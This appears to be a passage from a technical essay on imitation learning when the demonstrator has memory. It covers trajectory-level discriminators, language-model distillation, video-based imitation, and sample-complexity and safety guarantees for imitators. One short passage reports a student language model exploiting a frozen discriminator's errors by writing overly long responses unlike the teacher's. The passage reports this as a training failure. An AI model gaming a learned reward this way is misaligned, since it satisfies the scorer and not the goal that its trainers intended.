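The formula for the best per-step discriminator carries over, with episodes in place of state-action pairs. If an episode $\tau$ has probability $P_E(\tau)$ under the demonstrator and $P_\pi(\tau)$ under the imitator, the optimal score is

$$D^*(\tau)=\frac{P_E(\tau)}{P_E(\tau)+P_\pi(\tau)}$$

The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ are therefore the ratio of the two probabilities. Each probability is a product of a starting-state factor, the transition factors and the action probabilities. Without confounding, the road responds to both drivers in the same way, so everything except the action probabilities cancels:

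$$\log\frac{D^*(\tau)}{1-D^*(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

A term is positive when the demonstrator is more likely than the imitator to take that action after that history. To see how the terms add up, suppose the lorry driver checks his straps at exactly one of ten stops, and his memoryless copy happens to check only at the third.

| Stop | Action | Driver's probability | Copy's probability | Term (nats) |
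|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no check | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0 |
| 2 | no check | 8/9 | 9/10 | −0.01 |
| 3 | check | 1/8 | 1/10 | 0.22 |
| 4 to 10 | no check | 1 | 9/10 | 0.11 each |

The total is 0.95, which gives a score of 0.72. If the copy checks again at the sixth stop, the run scores zero, because the driver has zero probability of doing that there. A per-step discriminator returns 1/2 for every line of both runs.

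If the learner uses the log-odds as its reward, its average reward is $-\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_E)$. On the street with traffic islands, "always left" scores better than the copy under this divergence, so a memoryless imitator trained on this reward ends up always going to one side.

Under confounding, the transition factors no longer cancel, and the score depends partly on luck. For example, if the courier's imitator is locked out at the first building, the whole day scores zero, even though the imitator had no way of knowing how to avoid it.

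### When per-step scores can add up to the same total

If both policies are memoryless, each term in the log-odds depends only on the current state, the action and the step number, so a sum of scores for single state-action pairs can equal the log-odds exactly. If the imitator is memoryless but the demonstrator is not, no such sum can equal the log-odds.

To see why, suppose such a sum equaled the log-odds. The product of the demonstrator's action probabilities would then be a product of weights $w_t(s_t,a_t)$, one per step. Her probability of taking an action after a given history is the total probability of all episodes that begin with that history and action, divided by the total probability of all episodes that begin with that history. The weights of the earlier steps appear in both totals and cancel. The remaining weights and transitions depend on the past only through the current state,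 so she would have to be memoryless.

When both policies have memory, their dependence on the past can cancel. For example, if the imitator is identical to the demonstrator, every term is zero.

Stopping the sum at step $t$ gives the log-odds for the episode so far, and the difference between successive values is the term for one step. A perfect discriminator that scored every partial episode could therefore show the learner exactly which action distinguished it from the demonstrator, whereas a trajectory-level discriminator gives only the total.

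### Why the field moved to single pairs

Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed a trajectory-level method in 2016 but did not test it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built and tested it under the name GAN-GCL (GCL stands for "guided cost learning", an older method). Its discriminator has the form

$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{f_\theta(\tau)}+\pi(\tau)}$$

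Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode under the imitator's policy, which the program can compute, and $f_\theta$ is a learned network. Comparing this score with the optimal score shows that perfect training makes $e^{f_\theta(\tau)}$ match the probability of the episode under the demonstrator's behavior. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that this probability grows exponentially with the episode's total reward, so $f_\theta$ also estimates the reward she was pursuing.

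Fu and colleagues then replaced the episode with a single state-action pair and $\pi(\tau)$ with $\pi(a\mid s)$, and called the result adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations each from a program trained on the true reward. The figures are total rewards, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | What it scores | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
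|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | whole episodes | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | single pairs | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | single pairs | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Demonstrator | | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

GAN-GCL came close to the other methods only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it did about as well as a random policy, which earned −11.5. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories, and to a discriminator that overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

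The variance comes from the other choices in the trajectory. Suppose a driver passes 100 traffic islands and goes left at each with probability 0.6, independently, while the imitator tosses a fair coin. Going left adds $\log(0.6/0.5)=0.18$ to the log-odds and going right adds $\log(0.4/0.5)=-0.22$, a difference of 0.41. A learner that receives a separate reward for each choice can measure this difference directly. If it receives only the total, the difference is mixed with the effects of the other 99 choices, whose sum has a standard deviation of about 2. The learner then needs about 10,000 drives to measure the effect of one choice to within a tenth of its size.

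Trajectory-level discriminators overfit because they have fewer examples to learn from. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give a per-step discriminator 50,000 examples of the demonstrator's behaviour, but a trajectory-level discriminator only 50. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to match the episodes of a demonstrator with memory grows exponentially with episode length.

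The comparison by Fu and colleagues shows only the drawbacks of scoring whole episodes. Their demonstrators were trained programs whose actions depended only on the current state, so a trajectory-level discriminator had no memory or plan to detect. The result still shaped later work. For example, the primer by Gleave and Toyer notes that GAN-GCL performs poorly and that scoring entire trajectories can complicate training, before moving on to AIRL.

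AIRL's main advantage over GAIL is that its learned reward can be reused when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a correction for how promising the current and next states are. They learned the reward on a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with −43.4 using the best GAN-GCL reward and 315.5 using the true reward.

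However, AIRL learns the wrong reward when the demonstrator has memory. Its training reaches equilibrium when the discriminator returns 1/2 for every state-action pair, so at the memoryless copy $e^{f(s,a)}$ equals the copy's action probability. For the driver who passes every traffic island on the same side, $f$ is $\log\tfrac12$ for both left and right. Interpreted as her reward, $f$ would imply that she doesn't care which side she takes, but she never switches.

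### A discriminator made of two policies

Because the environment's factors cancel, a program can build a trajectory-level discriminator out of policies alone. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, do this with two policies, the imitator's current policy $\pi_G$ and an adjustable one, $\tilde\pi$:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\prod_t\pi_G(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

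(In this formula $\tilde\pi$ is their adjustable policy, which need not be the Markov projection.) Their algorithm, ASAF, repeats three steps.

1. Run $\pi_G$ and record its episodes.
2. Adjust $\tilde\pi$ so that $D$ separates the demonstrations from those episodes as well as possible.
3. Use $\tilde\pi$ as the new $\pi_G$.

ASAF needs no reinforcement learning. The classification error depends directly on each action probability in the product, so every step gets its own correction and there is no single reward to divide among many choices. Barde and colleagues prove that the best $\tilde\pi$ produces the demonstrator's trajectory distribution, whatever $\pi_G$ is.

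The proof assumes that all the policies, including the demonstrator's, are fixed functions of the current state. The logarithm of the odds is then a sum of scores for single state-action pairs, even though the discriminator reads the whole episode. If the demonstrator has memory, ASAF can come to rest at the same memoryless copy as GAIL. With both policies equal to the copy, $D$ is 1/2 for every episode, and the gradient is half the difference between two averages of

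$$\sum_t\nabla\log\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

one over the demonstrator's episodes and one over the copy's. A sum over steps has the same average whenever the occupancy measures are equal, so the gradient is zero.

The remedy is to replace $\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ with $\tilde\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$, for example by using a recurrent network. The environment's factors still cancel, and the discriminator can then equal the optimal one for a demonstrator with memory. But it would still have to learn from a limited number of demonstrations how actions depend on long histories.

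Barde and colleagues compared discriminators that score complete episodes, windows and single steps. On simple control tasks with ten demonstrations, all three quickly matched the demonstrator's reward, and the best windows were between 32 and 200 steps long. On simulated walking robots with 25 demonstrations, scoring complete episodes worked significantly worse than scoring windows or single steps. These episodes either last 1,000 steps or end when the robot falls, and the full-length version has to collect several before each update.

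The ASAF experiments in a bomb-laying game used 150 recordings of a program that had won a 2018 competition. All three versions of ASAF beat GAIL and AIRL, as did behavioural cloning. The game requires a long routine of approaching the opponent, laying a bomb and retreating, but winning it doesn't show that the imitator reproduced the program's choices over a whole game.

### One reward at the end

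In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) tested a trajectory-level discriminator in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where the imitator receives a written instruction and sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. Two of the tasks require the discriminator to remember the episode. "Pick up the box in front of you" refers to where the box was at the start, and "put the green ball next to the red key" differs from moving the key to the ball, although the final scene may look the same. A third task, going to an object of a given colour and type, does not require memory.

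Both the policy and the discriminator were recurrent networks. The discriminator took the instruction and the complete episode as input, and the policy received a reward only at the last step. Żołna and colleagues chose to reward only the last step because a discriminator trained on complete episodes gives unreliable scores partway through. This also removes the incentive to prolong an episode that a positive reward at every step can create.

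The figures are success rates in percent. Each full dataset contained as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning needed to succeed in more than 99% of attempts, which ranged from 125,000 to 354,000. In the last column, the researchers used the true outcome to remove the imitator's successful episodes from the discriminator's training data.

| Task | All data | 1/8 of data | 1/64 of data | All data, partial episodes also scored | 1/64 of data, successes removed |
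|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to an object | 98.7 | 86.6 | 52.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| pick up an object described by its starting position | 98.2 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| put one object next to another | 94.9 | 80.8 | 26.9 | 85.0 | 66.7 |

One score per episode was therefore enough to learn tasks that depend on memory, given a very large dataset. With 1/64 of the data, the method did no better than cloning, which succeeded in 67.3%, 65.2% and 26.8% of attempts. Żołna and colleagues did not run a per-step discriminator on these tasks, so the table doesn't show how much the imitator gained from a discriminator with memory.

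Scoring partial episodes made the results worse, although in theory it gives the learner more precise feedback. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the opening of a demonstration is hard to distinguish from the opening of an episode that later fails. This fits the log-odds formula, which has only a few terms for a short opening, so the optimal score is often close to 1/2. A discriminator with limited data then learns mostly from noise.

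### Successful episodes with the wrong label

Żołna and colleagues attribute the weak results to "false negatives". The discriminator is trained to label every episode by the imitator as "not the demonstrator", even those that carry out the instruction perfectly. As the imitator improves, its episodes become harder to tell from the demonstrator's, and the discriminator starts relying on incidental details of the recordings. It can then score a success as low as a failure. Removing the imitator's successful episodes from the training data raised success on all three tasks, most of all when data were scarce.

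In practice nobody has the true outcome to filter with, so they instead paired each of the imitator's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction and trained the discriminator to reject the mismatch. They also trained a second discriminator to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With 1/64 of the data, this raised success to between 96.5% and 98.9%.

However, this changes what the imitator learns. Labelling a successful episode as a failure is an error if the aim is only to complete the task, but some successes deserve a low score when the imitator should act as a person would. For example, an imitator of a lorry driver might deliver every load without ever checking the straps, though the driver never works that way. The mismatched-instruction method trains the discriminator to judge whether an episode fits its instruction, so it no longer penalises the imitator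 for doing the job in an unusual way.

Żołna and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator that ignores the instruction and only distinguishes the imitator's episodes from the demonstrator's, which would restore that penalty. It made almost no difference with all the data, but with 1/64 of the data, adding it to the mismatched-instruction method alone cut success on the "put next to" task from 91.4% to 59.4%. So when demonstrations are few, pressure to resemble the demonstrator can make an imitator worse at the task. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on another program's recorded trajectories, also allows for cases in which discriminator accuracy and task success diverge.

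### Whole responses in text

Language models offer a cleaner test of learning from one score per episode. A language model reads all the text so far before it adds each token (a word or part of a word), so the recorded state is the full history. A memoryless policy on that state can represent any pattern in the text. The environment also adds no randomness, which leaves the problem of dividing one score among many choices.

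SeqGAN, a text generator from 2017, used a discriminator that scored only finished sequences. To value an unfinished sequence, the program completed it several times and averaged the scores. This is possible because a program can easily return to any point in a text, whereas a car cannot return to the moment before it changed lanes.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a simpler scheme to train a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. They had 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat but no access to its token probabilities. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student, reads the prompt and the whole response, and returns one score $D$. It learns by comparing a teacher's response $y_T$ with a student's response $y_S$ to the same prompt, with the loss

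$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The score then serves as the student's reward for the whole response, which can be up to 1,536 tokens long.

This score estimates the same log-odds as before. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for $y$ to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on $x$. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so apart from the constant, the score is a sum of one term per token. The discriminator learns this sum from text samples without being given the individual terms.

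Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o, another language model, grade the answers. On held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, and 50.8 after adversarial training. The teacher scored 51.7. One score per episode can therefore train a policy that makes hundreds of choices, although GAN-GCL failed to do this on its harder control tasks.

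The starting point probably explains part of the difference. Before adversarial training, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data and trained the discriminator alongside it. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the final score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. They explain that without warm-up, the discriminator tells the two models apart too easily at first. The driver's imitator would also benefit from starting as a clone that takes the history as input.

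The discriminator also has to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it and continued to train the student, the student began to exploit its errors after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. But if the discriminator learns only from the student's latest responses, its target shifts with every update, so Ma and colleagues drew half of its comparisons from a pool of recent student responses. Compared with training on fresh responses alone, this raised win rates and similar quality measures by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. The older responses bias the score, which no longer compares the teacher with the current student alone. Ma and colleagues show that the pool improves the estimate only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of this bias.

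These experiments measure the quality of the answers, not their resemblance to the teacher's. The student trained by ordinary fine-tuning shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did, but received lower grades. In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues gave the teacher a distribution with several peaks and restricted the student to a single bell curve. Fine-tuning spread the student over all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it on those it could reach. Like the memoryless driver who always goes left, the adversarially trained student produced things the teacher would produce but left out part of the teacher's range.

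### Matching events in the right order

With only one demonstration, a designer cannot estimate a trajectory distribution but can still score whether an imitator does the same things in the same order. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) study robots that learn from one video whose pace differs from their own. They construct a case in which each of three common methods fails. Methods for this problem usually compare the robot's video with the demonstration frame by frame.

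- Optimal transport pairs up the frames of the two videos so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It ignores order, so a robot that visits every stage of the task in reverse can earn the same reward as one that gets it right.
- Dynamic time warping forces the pairing to run forwards in time but lets many frames match the same stage. A robot that stalls at an intermediate stage until the last few frames can score as well as one that finishes.
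- TemporalOT matches frames only if they occur at about the same time. If the video's pace is uneven, a slow robot that never reaches the later stages can beat one that completes the task.

Their alternative, ORCA, treats each frame of the demonstration as a stage and tracks how well the robot has covered the stages in order. Let $m_j(t)$ measure how closely the robot's frame at time $t$ matches stage $j$, from 0 to 1. Write $K_j(t)$ for the coverage of the first $j$ stages by time $t$, with $K_0(t)=1$. Then

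$$K_j(t)=\max\big(m_j(t)\,K_{j-1}(t),\;K_j(t-1)\big)$$

The robot either keeps the coverage it already had or improves it by matching stage $j$ now, with that match weighted by how well it has covered the earlier stages. The reward at time $t$ is the coverage of all stages but the last, multiplied by how well the current frame matches the last stage.

Suppose a driver's demonstration has three stages: check the mirror, signal and change lanes. A frame scores 1 for a stage it matches and 0.1 for any other. An imitator that follows this order earns 1 at the third step, while one that signals, checks the mirror and then changes lanes earns 0.1 because it never signals after the mirror check. Optimal transport gives both the same total, since each drive contains one frame for every stage.

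Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using videos in which all but the first fifth of the movement ran five to ten times faster. ORCA's average reward, as a fraction of the demonstrator's, was 0.50. The three frame-matching methods scored 0.11 (TemporalOT), 0.04 (optimal transport) and 0.01 (dynamic time warping), all below the 0.16 scored by a simple rule that counted the stages reached.

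ORCA can still reward a robot for skipping a stage that it nearly matches. In one task, the robot had to push a bottle with a stick it first picked up. A policy trained on ORCA's reward from the beginning pushed the bottle without the stick, because the arm started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit. Training first with TemporalOT's reward, which makes the robot spend equal time on every stage, fixed this. With videos at the normal pace, this pretraining raised the average from 0.33 to 0.57.

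Because ORCA tolerates different speeds, it does not reproduce timing. An imitator of the driver who always waits three seconds at a stop sign would get more reward by moving off sooner, since it would reach the final stage earlier. One video also shows only one of a person's plans, so an imitator of the driver who tosses a coin before the traffic islands would learn whichever side she took in that video.

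## What can be guaranteed about imitating a demonstrator with memory?

Arguing that an imitator is safe because it acts like a person requires a guarantee about whole episodes. The number of demonstrations alone can't provide that guarantee, because some demonstrators use their memory in ways that no realistic number of demonstrations would reveal.

### A rule with a million entries

Suppose a driver passes 20 traffic lights on her way home. Each is red or green with equal probability, whatever she does. At the end she either stops for bread or drives on, following a fixed rule that sets her choice for each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of lights. The rule has no pattern, so knowing her choice for one sequence doesn't help predict her choice for another. After 10,000 logged drives, a learner has seen fewer than 1% of the sequences, and for the rest it can only guess.

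Lazzati and Metelli prove a lower bound with a construction of this kind. Each step brings one of several equally likely states. The demonstrator takes the same action at every step except the last, where her choice between two actions depends on the whole sequence. With $M$ possible sequences and $N$ demonstrations, a given sequence is missing from the data with probability $(1-1/M)^N$. If the rule is equally likely to be any of the possible rules, a guess on a missing sequence is wrong half the time. The average total variation distance between the learner's episodes and hers is therefore at least

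$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1M\Big)^{N}$$

Some rule must be at least as hard as the average one, so for that rule the distance is still at least $1/(2e)$, about 0.18, after $N=M-1$ demonstrations. The number $M$ grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For the driver with 20 lights, the bound is 0.495 after 10,000 drives and 0.19 after a million, and it falls to 0.01 after about 4.1 million. Each extra light doubles the number of drives needed to reach a given bound.

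The bound holds even if the learner knows exactly how the environment works, so the practice episodes that adversarial imitation relies on can't help. Asking the driver questions wouldn't help much either. No one's actions affect the lights, so one question at the end of a drive reveals one entry of her rule, just as a demonstration does.

So recording many drives doesn't guarantee that the imitator will match the driver unless we also assume something about her memory. The bound is not evidence that real people are this hard to imitate, because the driver would need a table with a million entries to follow her rule, and human habits usually have much shorter descriptions.

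### Cloning a demonstrator with a few bits of memory

A guarantee is possible if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited set $\Pi$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy in $\Pi$ that makes the recorded episodes most probable. Cloning is then the standard statistical problem of estimating a distribution over complete episodes from $n$ samples.

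Their result uses the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

It lies between 0 and 2, and the total variation distance is never larger than its square root. If $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy satisfies

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

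where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The length of the episode does not appear.

The policies in this theorem depend on the current state and step, but the state can be the full history, as Foster and colleagues assume for language models. The set $\Pi$ may therefore contain history-dependent policies, but including them increases $\log|\Pi|$.

The driver who passes every traffic island on the same side shows how few demonstrations a policy with memory can need. Suppose $\Pi$ contains every policy that chooses a side based only on the previous side. Each policy needs three probabilities of going left: at the first island, after going left and after going right. If each is a whole number of percent, there are $101^3$ policies, about a million, and the natural logarithm of that number is 13.8. With $\delta=0.05$, about 3,400 drives are enough to bring the total variation distance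 below 0.1, whether she passes ten islands or ten thousand. With ten islands, her memoryless copy stays at a distance of 0.998 however many drives it learns from. If $\Pi$ instead allowed a separate probability for every possible history, the same guarantee would take about 945,000 drives for ten islands, and that number would roughly double with each additional island.

Usually nobody knows what the demonstrator remembers. Suppose the log contains ten distinct situations and two actions, and she has a few bits of memory that she updates after each step by a fixed but unknown rule. A policy then needs an action probability for each combination of situation and memory, and a new memory value for each combination of situation, memory and action.

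| Bits of memory | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Drives that guarantee a distance below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 120 | 24,600 |
| 2 | 296 | 59,700 |
| 3 | 702 | 141,000 |

These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, because the theorem covers the worst policy in the set.

For safety, the most useful consequence concerns particular bad events. An inequality that Foster and colleagues use in their proofs implies that, for any event $B$,

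$$P_{\hat\pi}(B)\le 2P_E(B)+D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E)$$

With three bits of memory and 141,000 drives, the last term is at most 0.01, so an event that happens on 0.1% of the demonstrator's drives happens on at most 1.2% of the imitator's. The event can be any combination of steps, such as a lorry driver taking the steep short cut with unchecked straps, which makes the guarantee much stronger than one about single steps. It is still too weak for catastrophes, because bringing the last term down to one in a million would take about 1.4 billion drives.

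Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about episode length on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the imitator's reward and the demonstrator's did not grow with length. It did grow in a third task, which was to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that each closes in the right order. Longer strings require remembering more open brackets, and the demonstrator's network had larger weights for longer strings, a sign that it needed a more complex policy.

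In all these experiments, the demonstrator was a trained network and the imitator had the same architecture, so $\Pi$ contained the demonstrator's policy, which nobody can ensure when the demonstrator is a person.

### When the demonstrator is outside the set

Foster and colleagues also prove a version for demonstrators whose policy is not in $\Pi$:

$$D_H^2\le\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+2\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\log\big(1+\chi^2(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi)\big)+2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

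Here $1+\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)^2/Q(\tau)$, which is large if $Q$ gives very little probability to episodes that are common under $P$. The last term accounts for imperfect training.

More data do not reduce the middle term. For the driver with the islands, the best memoryless policy is the coin-tossing copy, and $1+\chi^2$ equals $2^{T-1}$ for $T$ islands. With ten islands, the middle term is 12.5. The squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so every policy satisfies the guarantee.

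The guarantee can be empty even when the imitation is good. For the driver who passes all 1,000 islands on the same side on only 1% of her drives, the copy is within 0.01 in total variation distance, but the middle term is over 1,300 because the copy gives those drives almost no probability. A safety argument that relies on this theorem therefore needs good evidence about the form of the demonstrator's memory, and an approximately correct set of policies may not be enough.

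The training term $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ can be large even when the error on each line is small, because it is the shortfall in log-probability over a whole episode. If a network falls short of the best policy in $\Pi$ by 0.001 nats per line, the shortfall over an hour's drive logged ten times a second is 36 nats, and the guarantee is again empty. Imperfect training therefore makes the bound depend on episode length again, unless the error per line shrinks as drives get longer.

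The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to the imitator as it did to the demonstrator, so it does not cover the courier whose log omits the caretaker's texts.

### Close at every moment or close throughout

Block and colleagues avoid having to describe the demonstrator's memory by guaranteeing only the distribution at each time step.

To compare the two sets of episodes, we can match each of the demonstrator's drives with one of the imitator's and count the pairs that are more than some distance $\varepsilon$ apart. A guarantee at each time step allows a new pairing for every moment, whereas a guarantee about whole episodes requires the same pairing for the whole drive.

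At any given island, half of the demonstrator's drives and half of her copy's go left, so we can pair the drives to agree there. But however we pair whole drives, at least 99.8% of the pairs disagree at one or more of the ten islands. The loss is therefore zero when measured separately at each moment and 0.998 when measured jointly over the whole drive.

In the method of Block and colleagues, the imitator predicts a sequence of actions from a window of recent states, so a joint guarantee also requires that the demonstrator's memory reach no further back than that window. A robot halfway round an obstacle meets this condition for that obstacle, because its recent positions show which side it chose. It fails the condition if the side it took at the first obstacle is supposed to determine its side at a second one much later.

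Their theorem, in its informal version, bounds the probability that the two trajectories are at least $\varepsilon$ apart by an expression of the form

$$H\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[W_h\big]$$

up to factors that depend on the robot's stability. $W_h$ is the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's and imitator's action distributions, given the observation at step $h$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the first term but increases the second. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the learning errors have to fall by a factor of eight to halve the bound.

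The imitator outputs feedback controllers along with its planned actions. The controllers pull the robot back towards the planned path to keep small errors from growing. Training also adds noise to the recorded states, and the robot adds the same noise when it runs. The noise makes the action probabilities change gradually between nearby states, even where the demonstrator's behaviour splits abruptly into going left and going right. In a simulation of a small flying robot, an imitator with feedback controllers and suitable noise did better after one demonstration than an imitator with neither did after ten. The demonstrations came from a control program, so the experiment did not test human memory.

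A guarantee at each time step is useful for hazards that are visible at a single moment, such as being too close to the kerb. The probability of ever entering such a state is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, so small errors at every step give a bound for the whole drive. The per-step guarantee gives no similar bound for hazards that consist of a sequence, such as flashing the lights and then driving on.

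### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

An imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help does not always achieve higher expected reward than one that learns from recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies environments with $|S|$ states and episodes of $H$ steps. It proves that, in the worst case, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by an amount proportional to $|S|H^2/N$. This holds whether the imitator receives $N$ recorded episodes or can question the demonstrator throughout $N$ episodes of its own. In states it has never visited, it knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor what would happen next. If the state has to include the demonstrator's memory, three bits of memory multiply $|S|$ by eight, and treating the full history as the state makes $|S|$ exponentially large.

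But an imitator can also avoid guessing by asking questions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses this idea to imitate a demonstrator whose choices may be random and may depend on everything recorded so far. The environment never has to restart, so the imitator gets no practice episodes. The imitator starts with a countable set of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and at every step it does the following.

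1. Update the weights using only the actions that the demonstrator chose herself.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, $\theta$, let the demonstrator choose the action.

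Suppose the driver always keeps to one side of the traffic islands, and the imitator has two candidate models with equal prior weight. The "keeper" tosses a coin at the first island and then stays on that side, while the "tosser" tosses a new coin at every island. Both models give left a probability of 1/2 at the first island, so the imitator tosses a coin without asking the driver. Suppose it goes left. At the second island, the keeper gives left a probability of 1 and the tosser gives it 1/2, so the imitator goes left with the lower probability, 1/2. It never goes right without asking, because the keeper gives right a probability of 0. With the remaining probability of 1/2, it asks the driver, who also goes left.

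Each answer halves the tosser's weight relative to the keeper's. With $\alpha=0.001$, the tosser drops out after ten answers, and the imitator stops asking. Unlike the memoryless copy, the imitator has never switched sides, even before it had identified the right model.

The protection depends on the true model staying in the set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the model's prior weight. In this example, that probability is at least 99.8%.

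As long as the true model remains, the imitator's own probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's. When we include the cases where the demonstrator chooses the action herself, the action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times hers. These factors multiply over an episode. In the example, $\theta$ is 0 at the first of ten islands and at most 1/2 at the others, so any event is at most $1.5^9$, or about 38, times as likely as it would be with the driver in control. Events that are impossible for her remain impossible. Once the imitator has almost stopped asking her, the factor for later steps is close to 1.

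### What the general theorems cost

The theorems of Cohen and colleagues apply to any countable set of models, so they allow for much worse cases than this. They bound the expected total of the cubed query probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The questions therefore become rare, although they may never stop completely. In the example with the islands, the bound is 120 billion, while the true total is about 2.5.

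Their main safety theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator when the event is very unlikely under the demonstrator. The bound shrinks only slowly as the event gets rarer. For ten islands and the two models above, it falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the driver is less than about $10^{-9900}$, so the simple factor of 38 is far more informative here.

The chance of losing the true model can also be as high as $\alpha/w$, so keeping it below one in a million requires $\alpha$ to be a million times smaller than $w$. But the query bound grows with $1/\alpha^3$, so such a small $\alpha$ makes the bound enormous. Since $\alpha$ has to scale with $w$, the bound grows with the fourth power of $1/w$. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, which would usually raise the weight of the true model quickly.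 They also say that $w$ has to be estimated and that they have no general method for doing so.

In their toy simulation, the imitator needed far fewer questions than the theorem allows. A travel agency employee chose four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, and the imitator had about half a million models of her preferences. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with around 4% of them. But the employee's choices depended only on which client was asking, so the simulation did not test whether the method can imitate a demonstrator with memory.

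The guarantee needs three other conditions. First, the environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator must ignore who chose the earlier actions. Second, she can remember everything in the shared record, but she can't act on private information that also affects what happens next, so the guarantee doesn't cover the courier with the caretaker's text. Third, she must be available whenever the imitator is unsure. This may be practical for choosing restaurants, but in a car someone has to be ready to take the wheel at any moment.

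Handing over control when plausible models disagree could be part of a safety argument even without these worst-case numbers. One could measure how often the imitator asks and use the factor of $1+\theta$ per step to bound how much more likely bad events become. But this still requires one of the candidate models to be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. Suppose the driver keeps to one side except when a parked lorry blocks it, and neither model includes this exception. If no lorry appears during the first ten answers, the imitator drops the tosser and stops asking. When it later reaches a lorry parked on its side, it drives on without asking her because only the keeper is left.
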